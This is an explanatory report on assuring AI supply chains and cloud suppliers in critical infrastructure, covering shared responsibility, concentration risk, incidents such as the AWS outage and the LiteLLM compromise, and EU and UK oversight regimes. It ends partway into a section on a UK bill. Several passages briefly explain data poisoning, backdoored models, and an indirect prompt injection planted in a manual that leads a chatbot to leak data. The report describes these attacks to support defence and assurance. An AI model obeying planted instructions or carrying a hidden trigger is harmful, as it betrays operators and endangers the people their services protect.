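# Independent assurance of AI supply chains and cloud providers in critical infrastructure

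## What is an AI supply chain, and what does it mean to assure one?

An AI supply chain is everything that others supply to make an AI system work: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services. Assurance is evidence, gathered and judged against stated criteria, that gives someone justified confidence in a claim about a system or a supplier. Critical infrastructure means services, such as energy, water, health, transport, telecoms and finance, whose failure would seriously harm a society. The operators of these services increasingly buy AI built by others, and much of it runs on computers they do not own. They have to decide how far to trust systems that they did not make and often cannot inspect.

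### The six components

In March 2026 eight national cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. Australia's agency had published a first version in October 2025, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it for the revision. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, lists six kinds of component:

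- Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Anyone who can alter the examples can alter the model. This attack, data poisoning, is hard to notice because the datasets are so large.
- A model is the structure that turns inputs into outputs, using patterns learned from the training data. Most of it consists of numbers called weights. An attacker can tamper with the weights, or pack malicious code into the model's file so that the code runs when somebody loads it.
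- Software covers the development frameworks, libraries and other programs around the model. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware as well.
- Infrastructure is the computing, storage and networking on which the system runs.
- Hardware means the physical machines, above all graphics processors and other chips that speed up AI calculations. The agencies consider most risks to hardware and infrastructure much the same as in ordinary computing, though the special chips bring drivers and firmware of their own that an attacker can exploit.
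- Third-party services are whatever an outside company runs on the customer's behalf, from data storage to the entire AI system.

Third-party services overlap with everything else on the list, since a model rented over the internet is also software and a service. The agencies advise organisations to demand an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a system contains.

### An electricity company buys an assistant

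Suppose a regional electricity company buys an alarm-triage assistant for its control room from a software firm. When a storm brings down a line, equipment across the network can send alarms faster than the staff can read them. The assistant groups the alarms, ranks them by urgency and suggests which procedure to open.

A separate developer trained the language model that the software firm uses in its product. The assistant sends this model each batch of alarms, together with instructions and extracts from the electricity company's manuals. A cloud provider, a company that rents out computing and storage, runs the model in its data centres. The electricity company has a contract only with the software firm.

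The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has tried to divide the duties among parties like these in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The framework's roles apply to the electricity company roughly as follows, though real contracts vary.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | Its alarms and manuals; the assistant's answers | Which data the assistant may read; who uses it; when staff overrule it | Properly classified data; a plan for incidents |
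| Software firm | The application; what it sends to the model and gets back | The application, its filters and access limits; the choice of model | Tested safeguards around the model |
| Model developer | The training data, the training process, known weaknesses | The model and its versions | Documentation; notice of new versions and weaknesses |
| Cloud provider | Its machines, network and platform | Hardware, platform software, updates | Uptime; separation between customers; notice of platform incidents |

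Nobody in the table sees the whole system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh called this problem the "accountability horizon" in 2023, a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also uses. It means that a company can see little beyond the firms it has contracts with. The electricity company, for example, can see little beyond the software firm.

Asking more questions helps only up to a point. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the regulated user of an AI system may not learn of risks that arose further up the chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only once the system is in use. For instance, the software firm might shorten long alarm messages to save money, while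 the model might rely on the last line of a message to judge its urgency. Each part would pass its own tests, but the assistant would still give an urgent alarm too low a priority.

### Who answers for what

Cloud computing already divides such duties under the shared responsibility model. The provider and customer each secure the part of the system they control, and the division depends on the type of service. *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), from the US National Security Agency, describes the usual types. A customer that rents infrastructure, such as virtual servers, secures the operating system and applications, while the provider secures the physical machines and isolates customers from one another. If the customer rents a platform, the provider also secures the operating system and platform software, and the customer secures its own application code. With finished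 software, such as email, the customer is responsible only for the settings, user accounts and its own data.

Even this fairly simple scheme goes wrong. The NSA warns that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does, and so fail to act themselves. Customers usually cannot test the provider's underlying infrastructure, so they depend on assessments by outsiders. Providers also update their services constantly, and an update can weaken security.

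Microsoft has adapted the shared responsibility model to AI, with separate layers for the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. It recommends that customers start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because these require the least expertise and leave the customer with the fewest duties. But buyers of finished AI software, such as the electricity company, have limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data, which CoSAI lists as a risk.

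AI blurs the division of responsibility between provider and customer, mainly because a language model takes its instructions as text written by several parties. In the control room, staff type questions, and the software firm's standing instructions, called the system prompt, accompany every request. Background extracts come from the manuals, and the model developer adds safety instructions. CoSAI assigns responsibility for each kind of text. A customer that buys finished software is responsible for what its users type, while the application's developer is responsible for the system prompt and the retrieved extracts. A customer that rents a platform is responsible for the system prompt, and responsibility for the extracts is "shared".

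The example combines both arrangements, because the electricity company buys finished software from a firm that itself rents a platform. The software firm therefore answers to the electricity company for extracts from manuals that the electricity company wrote, and shares responsibility for those extracts with a cloud provider that had no part in writing them. If an attacker plants a sentence in a manual and the model follows it as an instruction (an indirect prompt injection), this division of responsibility makes it far from obvious who is at fault.

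CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection makes a customer-facing chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. It holds the model developer accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, the cloud provider for containing the damage, and the application developer for the safeguards that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and for its incident procedures. CoSAI expects that, without this division of responsibility, the model developer would blame the configuration, the cloud provider would blame its customer and the application developer would blame the model.

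The scheme is a useful starting point for a contract, but many cells in its tables read "shared", even though CoSAI's governing principle is that each component has exactly one accountable party. The scheme also leaves penalties and liability to law and contracts, so an operator that adopts it still has to negotiate what happens when a supplier fails to do its part.

Responsibility can also shift without a signed agreement. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an update to the underlying model may introduce new errors into a product without the knowledge of the organisation that uses it. That organisation may also be unable to reverse the update. The software firm can then blame the new model, while the model's developer can blame how the firm integrated it.

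There is little evidence on how organisations cope with all this in practice. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), draws on a workshop in September 2025 and a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. Fourteen respondents (78%) reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) that it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The sectors surveyed include finance, transport and defence but not energy, water or health. The figures suggest that the problem is real even among people close to AI security, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is among operators.

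The workshop's discussion is more informative than its percentages. Plexal and GCSCC describe eleven "grey zones" where control or accountability is fragmented or unclear. One is the software firm's arrangement, in which customers reach a model in the cloud through a programming interface. This is quick to adopt, but the customer has limited oversight of the training data, the model's behaviour and the infrastructure behind it. Other grey zones include contractors who label training data, development tools that fetch updates automatically from public registries, and AI tools that staff use without permission. Plexal and GCSCC find "limited shared responsibility of risk" between providers and users of AI services.

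### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. Developers, organisations that deploy AI, and outside specialists can all do this. How much weight the result deserves depends partly on who produced it.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. The supplier carries out a first-party check. The check is still first-party if the supplier hires a consultant to do the work under its control, so an outside firm's name on a document does not by itself make the check independent. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as the electricity company or an auditor acting on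 its behalf. A third-party check must come from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user.

In this report, "third-party assurance" means assurance by a body independent of both supplier and customer. Cybersecurity guidance also uses "third party" for any outside supplier. A cloud provider is a third party in that sense, but a report it writes about itself is a first-party check.

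ISO/IEC also distinguishes testing from auditing. Testing determines a characteristic of something by following a set procedure. For example, the software firm might replay the alarms from past storms and count how often the assistant ranks the decisive one near the top. In an audit, an examiner gathers information and judges how far the supplier meets requirements fixed beforehand, such as testing every new version before release. The result may be an assurance report, which is an auditor's written opinion on a supplier's controls.

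Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the supplier has met the requirements. When a supplier makes this statement about itself, it is called a declaration. A certificate covers a defined scope, and the certifier has to repeat its checks to keep it valid. A certificate alone provides no contractual or legal guarantee. Certifiers can seek accreditation, a check on their own competence and impartiality. In the United Kingdom, the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredits them.

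Regulatory oversight is different again because regulators act under law. Depending on the statute, they can demand information, order changes or impose penalties, whether or not the supplier agreed to an examination. The standard would still class their checks as second-party, because it counts regulators that protect consumers and the public among those who represent users.

### Four claims that need different evidence

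When the electricity company asks for assurance about its assistant, it could be asking whether the service stays available, whether it is secure, whether each component is what its supplier says it is, or whether the model behaves acceptably.

Availability is the easiest property to check, since the cloud provider can log outages and control room operators will notice most of them. But a year without an outage is evidence only of availability, because the service could have answered every request on time with a faulty model or a different model from the one in the contract.

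Security is about whether intruders can read the data, alter the system or take it over. The evidence comes from audits of the supplier's controls and from penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Excellent controls at a cloud provider don't show that the model it hosts ranks alarms properly.

A buyer can check that a component is genuine by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file. If the buyer's checksum matches the supplier's, nobody has changed the file on the way. NCSC-NZ and its partners caution that a match only verifies the file against its source. If somebody poisoned a dataset before the supplier published it, the checksums will still match. The electricity company cannot make this comparison for the model, because the model's file never leaves the cloud provider's machines.

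Assuring a model's behaviour requires testing it on the task itself. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which added performance testing in its March 2026 changes, recommends testing at the start and at intervals afterwards. It warns that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. Good results do not show that a model is secure. An attacker can hide malware in a model's weights while the model performs as expected, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular input triggers the hidden behaviour. Good results also do not establish which model produced them, since two models may score alike on the same test.

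CoSAI suggests minimum evidence for buyers to require that reflects these differences. A cloud provider would supply an assurance report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on handling incidents. A model developer would supply documentation of the model and its training data, tests for bias, the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and a list of software components. The electricity company could collect all these documents and still not know whether the assistant ranks alarms correctly on its own network. Somebody would have to test the assistant on the company's own alarm records to find out.

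## How far does critical infrastructure depend on a few AI and cloud suppliers?

Concentration risk is the risk that one supplier's failure hits many operators at once. If most of the country's electricity network companies rent the same model for their alarm assistants from the same cloud provider, a single fault could affect all of their control rooms rather than just one. The best figures on this risk come from finance, especially British finance, and there are hardly any for most other sectors.

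### What British financial firms report

The main source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), the fourth edition of a survey it conducts with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The firms described and classified their own systems.

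The table compares the results with those of earlier surveys. It draws on DIGIT, Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). "High-materiality" systems are those a firm rates as most important to its business.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
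| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all | – | 16% | 7% |
| Share held by the three largest cloud providers | – | 73% | 79% |

The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys, so the trends are only rough. The cloud figures may not measure the same thing, since the 2026 figure covers "cloud and compute relationships". AI use is also uneven across the industry. Wraight reports that almost half the firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while ten firms accounted for 43% of the total. The 39% therefore depends heavily on what a few heavy users buy. The 53% describes a small number of systems, though more than in 2024.

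Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build, with 24% reporting deep knowledge of third-party systems and 77% reporting it for their own. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The reported figure does not separate suppliers' own statements from independent auditors' findings, so it does not measure third-party assurance. When asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% of respondents selected applying their usual model risk management rules to vendors' models.

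The 79% is a share of relationships, so a bank that pays for a second cloud as a fallback adds to the count even though it has made itself safer. The figure also doesn't measure how many firms would have to stop work if one of the three providers failed. Concentration was lower further up the chain in 2024, when the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, and the three largest data suppliers for 33%.

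Figures from other countries also show dependence on a few suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic, and that the three largest cloud providers served more than 80%. The model figures add up to far more than 100%, so many firms use several developers and may be able to move work between them. Some of these firms' regulators depend on the same suppliers, and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models.

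In the Bank and FCA survey of British firms, 40% rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

### Energy, health and other sectors

Figures of this kind are hard to find for energy, water or health, which the Plexal and GCSCC survey also left out. Most of the available evidence for these sectors comes from incidents, few of which involved AI. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processed insurance claims for much of the American health system, delayed payments to hospitals and prescriptions at pharmacies across the country. The attack shows how heavily a health service can depend on one software supplier, but it does not show how many hospitals share an AI supplier.

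The big cloud providers sell to every sector, so some of the concentration in finance probably exists elsewhere too, but the percentages for finance can't be assumed to hold in other sectors. An electricity company may rent its office software and AI from the cloud while keeping the systems that open and close circuit breakers on its own premises. How much harm a shared supplier could do depends on which systems rely on it, and a count of contracts does not show that.

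### Outage: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted its data centres in Northern Virginia for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.

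AWS updates those addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. That night one Enactor ran very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but this was no longer true by the time it applied the plan to the database's main address, so it overwrote a much newer plan. Another Enactor had meanwhile finished applying the newest plan and began deleting old ones, including the one the late Enactor had just applied. This removed every address for the database in that region, and the automation could not repair the damage.

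Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then there was a second problem. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had not been able to use the database and had gradually lost its registrations of the machines. When the database came back, the system tried to register them all again, but there were so many that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Servers already running continued to run, but customers could not start new virtual servers normally until early afternoon.

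heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Callers to companies that run their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open a support request for almost three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a system that checks accounts then returned faulty responses, which locked out legitimate users. Using a distant region did not fully protect customers either. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, could not run queries anywhere in the world with their usual type of login, because a defect made the service send requests to Northern Virginia.

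An outside auditor would probably not have found the original fault, which depended on the exact timing of several programs and which the people who wrote them had missed. But an auditor might well have exposed the missing recovery procedure by asking AWS to rehearse restoring its server-management system after a long loss of the database. There was reason to ask, because the same database had failed in the same region in September 2015 and disrupted other AWS services that depended on it (*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*). AWS has since said that it is building tests of that recovery.

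Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach those copies, though they fell out of sync with the tables in Northern Virginia. Customers could have found out some things by inspecting their own set-ups, but not the hidden link in Redshift.

### Compromise: LiteLLM, Mercor and Mixpanel

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI models from many developers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The code could steal passwords and access keys. The LiteLLM project says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, says the registry blocked them after almost three hours. The alert shows that the NHS took the threat seriously, but it is not evidence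 that any hospital had installed the package.

LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and release programs. The organisations in that count did not necessarily lose data.

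Mercor, a start-up that hires experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, was one firm that confirmed a breach. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), which also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of firms affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

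For a bank that uses an OpenAI model, the weak point was Trivy, four suppliers away. The bank buys from OpenAI, which bought data from Mercor, which used LiteLLM, which used Trivy. The bank has a contract only with OpenAI. The attackers got into a company that could have altered training data, but there is no public evidence that they altered any, and so no evidence that the bank's model changed.

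LiteLLM had prior assurance. It advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which covers how controls worked over a period, and a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. TechInformed notes that Delve, a compliance start-up, had reportedly handled the earlier certification. Delve has denied issuing fake reports and says that independent auditors write the opinions. Even a careful auditor of LiteLLM's own controls could have missed a scanner that outsiders corrupted later.

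Checksums would not have helped anyone who downloaded the malicious versions from the official registry, because the files matched their source. A firm that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided them, whether they were available for 40 minutes or three hours.

The incident was one of several. In May 2026 researchers at the company Aikido Security discovered an attack that had planted malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the Python package that the French model developer Mistral supplies to its customers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without the package. It had also rebuilt its release system in March, with isolated environments and stricter checks, according to the same update. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October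 attackers got into the release system again and published another version that stole credentials. Customers on the private enterprise edition were unaffected.

Data can also leak through a supplier that plays no part in running the AI. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website where developers manage their accounts. The attacker took names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said that the attacker had obtained no prompts, passwords, payment details or access keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Examining OpenAI's models would not have revealed this risk, but someone reviewing the data that OpenAI sent to its suppliers could have asked why an analytics firm needed customers' names.

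### Change without notice

AI suppliers change their products far more often than suppliers of pumps or transformers do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run the AI Consortium, a forum where people from banks, technology companies and universities discuss such problems. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members say firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which are introduced "often at short notice". Firms also have limited sight of how a model's performance changes. The consortium had already listed disruption from model updates among five key risks in the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* for October 2025. Both sets of minutes record members' opinions and do not count actual disruptions.

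A service can change without the supplier intending it. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different kind of job, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That September, Anthropic said its own evaluations had failed to capture the decline that users were reporting.

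No examination before purchase could have caught these faults, since they arose later. A buyer might have checked whether the contract promised notice of new versions, but Anthropic could not have warned customers about faults it had not found. To detect them, the electricity company would have had to keep replaying a fixed set of old alarms and comparing the answers. Even then, it could have missed an intermittent fault if the test did not reach the affected servers. It is harder still for a customer to tell that a supplier has deliberately swapped one model for another.

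### Withdrawal: Anthropic and the Defense Department

A supplier can also become unavailable while its product still works. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over Claude's terms of use. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

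The formal designation followed in March, and Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. At that point the Defense Department could keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could use Claude during the litigation.

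Testing Claude's accuracy or security would not have warned its users of the dispute, because it was about neither. Reading the contract might have warned them, since the restrictions on use were in writing and a customer could have compared them with what the department was likely to want. But a contractor that had built Claude into its own products was exposed to a dispute between two other parties, and could do little except have another model ready.

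At round tables the Bank of England (2026) held in February, some participants noted that switching between AI providers may become more difficult as firms embed models in agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) throughout their core business. A replacement model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm would have to retest every process.

### Do shared suppliers make the whole system more fragile?

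The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (October 2024) lists reliance on a few key AI service providers among the ways AI could raise operational risk in capital markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms. Wraight reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that trouble at one provider shared by thousands of firms can spread through the whole financial system.

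Firms can lower this risk by choosing different suppliers, though perhaps by less than they hope. Members of the AI Consortium said in February that shared dependencies can cause failures at many firms at once, even if their AI models differ. For example, two banks with different models may rent the same cloud or connect to their models through the same library. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a workshop's finding that concentration arises particularly in models and computing power, where there are few alternatives. The workshop based this partly on a survey of its members' professional network, so it is more informed opinion than measurement.

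The counterargument is that large providers are more reliable than the systems they replace. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, acknowledged in 2019 that cloud providers may make individual institutions significantly more resilient, because they spread their machines over wide areas and invest heavily in security. AWS's engineers found the source of the October failure within 50 minutes, at midnight, and a small bank with its own servers and two technicians might have taken longer. The technology companies' trade body, techUK, argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it keeps capability, control and a choice of suppliers.

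Both arguments can be true, because one is about how often each firm fails and the other is about how many firms fail at once. Imagine 100 banks that run their own systems, each of which fails independently on one day in 100. On average one bank is down each day, and ten are almost never down together. Now suppose all 100 move to a single cloud provider that fails on one day in 1,000. Each bank, and therefore the industry as a whole, loses 90% fewer days, but about once every three years all 100 banks are down on the same day.

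Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what customers can do during an outage. When one bank's cards stop working, people can pay with another bank's card or with cash if the shop accepts it. When every card stops working, many people cannot pay at all, so the harm grows faster than the number of banks affected. A household, by contrast, cannot switch to another electricity network during a power cut, so it benefits if its network company uses the more reliable supplier, and it may care little whether the next county also loses power. A simultaneous failure would still harm the household, because network companies lend each other repair crews after storms and none would have crews to spare.

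The numbers in the example are invented. Settling the argument for real operators would require outage records for the in-house systems that the cloud replaced, and companies seldom publish those. The case for large providers is also stronger for accidents than for attacks. Large providers have more money and better engineers, which makes them harder to break into, but a successful attacker reaches many customers at once, so an attack is worth more effort.

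An operator has little reason to consider the harm its choice of provider does to others. Each of the 100 banks could commission an excellent independent report on the provider and correctly conclude that moving would make its own service safer, but none of those reports would show that the other 99 had reached the same conclusion. Someone has to add up the contracts across firms, and the consortium's workshop in June was still calling for a shared understanding of which firms rely on which AI suppliers. The British Treasury has designated the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which are suppliers that regulators oversee directly because so many financial firms depend on them.

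## What do regulators demand of cloud providers and AI suppliers?

Regulators usually impose requirements on suppliers indirectly, through their customers. A bank that uses a cloud provider must examine the provider, write audit rights into the contract and plan for the provider's failure, and the regulator can punish the bank if it does this badly. The provider has only the duties it agreed to in the contract. A small bank can seldom change a cloud company's standard terms, and even a large bank cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same data centre. The European Union and the United Kingdom have therefore given financial regulators direct powers over a few suppliers. In energy, water and health, regulators still influence suppliers mostly through the operators.

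### How the EU selects critical providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. Each must keep a register of its contracts for digital services and mark those that support a "critical or important function". This is roughly a function whose failure would seriously damage the firm's business or make it breach its legal duties. The register also covers subcontractors on which such a service depends. A model developer two steps down the chain can therefore appear in the register if the supplier in between has named the developer.

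Three European Supervisory Authorities, covering banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, choose which providers to oversee. The securities authority, ESMA, announced the first selection in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities first collected the registers, which let them add up contracts across firms, something members of Britain's AI Consortium were still calling for in June 2026. Together with national regulators, they then assessed how critical each provider was. DORA's criteria are how far a large failure would spread, whether the provider's customers include systemically important institutions, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The authorities then notified the providers they considered critical, and each had six weeks to object before the decision became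 final.

On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies. The list included AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, the data-centre operator Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange, consultancies such as Accenture, and the financial data company Bloomberg. Financial firms may keep using a designated provider based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months.

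### What DORA's overseers can inspect and order

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated provider. The overseer examines how the provider manages the risks it creates for its customers. This includes the security and availability of its services, the protection of its buildings, its recovery plans, its tests and audits, how promptly it tells customers about incidents, and whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere.

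The lead overseer can demand contracts, security audit reports, incident reports and details of subcontractors. It can also inspect the provider's premises, copy records and question staff. Outside the EU, however, it can carry out an inspection only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. This limit matters because a fault abroad can affect European customers. During the October 2025 outage, for instance, some AWS customers could not query their data anywhere in the world because of a dependence on Northern Virginia.

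After examining a provider, the overseer can recommend that it install security updates faster, change contract terms that make a single point of failure more dangerous, or, in some circumstances, not use a subcontractor outside the EU. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain its refusal, and the overseer can make an inadequate explanation public.

The overseer can fine a provider only for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on what it has done afterwards. It cannot fine a provider for ignoring its recommendations. The fine can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, charged every day for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over the full six months.

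National regulators can put pressure on such a provider through its customers. As a last resort, they can order banks to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts with it. The threat is credible against a provider of payroll software but much less so against AWS, because forcing hundreds of banks off its cloud might cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

Under DORA, the financial firm must send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an update within 72 hours of the first report and a final report within about a month. To meet these deadlines, the firm needs its suppliers to tell it quickly what went wrong. At least every three years, the largest firms must also commission penetration tests that imitate real attackers. If a test covers a service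 the firm rents, the supplier has to take part. Several firms can share one test.

### Britain's critical third parties

The British Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are to financial firms and how many firms use them. It consults the regulators, notifies the supplier and considers its objections before deciding. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly.

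UK oversight of the first four critical third parties, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Five more firms followed on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). They are BlackRock, Bloomberg and three suppliers of payments and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Five companies are now on both the British and the EU lists, and Bloomberg's European director told Wraight that "a coherent global approach will be key."

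The British rules are more specific than DORA about the evidence a designated firm must produce:

- Within twelve months it must map the people, sites, technology and suppliers that each of its important services to finance depends on.
- It has to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each of those services and test whether it could stay within that level in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also rehearse its incident plan with a representative group of customers.
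- When a serious incident occurs, it reports to the regulators and the affected customers as soon as practicable, updates them as the situation changes, and sends a final report after it has resolved the incident.
- It sends the regulators a written self-assessment within three months of designation and every year after that, and gives its financial customers a summary.

Such tests might have revealed in advance that AWS lacked the recovery procedure it needed in October 2025. But the company chooses and runs its own scenarios, and its self-assessment is also a first-party check, even though a regulator reads it. For an outside view, the regulators can require a report from an independent expert or appoint an investigator.

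They can also direct a designated firm to act, censure it publicly, and limit or prohibit its services to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. As in the EU, the most severe sanction is hard to use against the most important providers. The rules also forbid a designated firm to imply that designation means regulatory approval, so a bank cannot treat it as a certificate. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes that banks remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency plans.

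### No independent model developer on either list

Neither the EU's list of 19 nor the British list of nine includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models, but their designation does not automatically bring those models under oversight. Wraight reports that, according to the Treasury, British oversight covers only specific systemic services, not a firm's entire operations. It therefore covers an AI model that a bank rents from Google Cloud only if the model is part of such a service or such a service depends on it.

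In a report on AI in finance, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026. The committee could not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to make designations, more than a year after the regime was set up. It also criticised the Bank of England for a "wait and see" approach to AI.

The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the phrase "wait and see" and listed the Bank's work on AI, including plans to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. On the delay, she said only that preparations were advancing and that Treasury officials were gathering the evidence they needed. She confirmed that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would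 threaten financial stability.

By early December the Treasury had designated the largest cloud providers but no independent model developer. That decision is defensible under the legal test, because a model does not qualify merely by being popular. Breeden wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in ways that would present systemic risk, though she expected risks to rise, "potentially rapidly". The October survey weakens the defence. It found that third parties supply 53% of firms' most important AI systems, though that figure includes every kind of supplier.

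A designated cloud company must manage its own supply chain, so regulators can ask how it would cope if it lost a model developer that one of its overseen services depends on. They can't do this when a developer sells directly to banks, so the bank still has to rely on its contract with the developer. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of financial authorities and firms that the Bank co-chairs, has published a model for dividing security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms, but neither side has to adopt it.

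### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Outside finance, Britain relies on 2018 regulations that cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some digital service providers, including cloud companies. The government told the House of Lords in July 2026 that these rules had "fallen out of date", according to the debate published by Westminster Brief. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to three groups of supplier.

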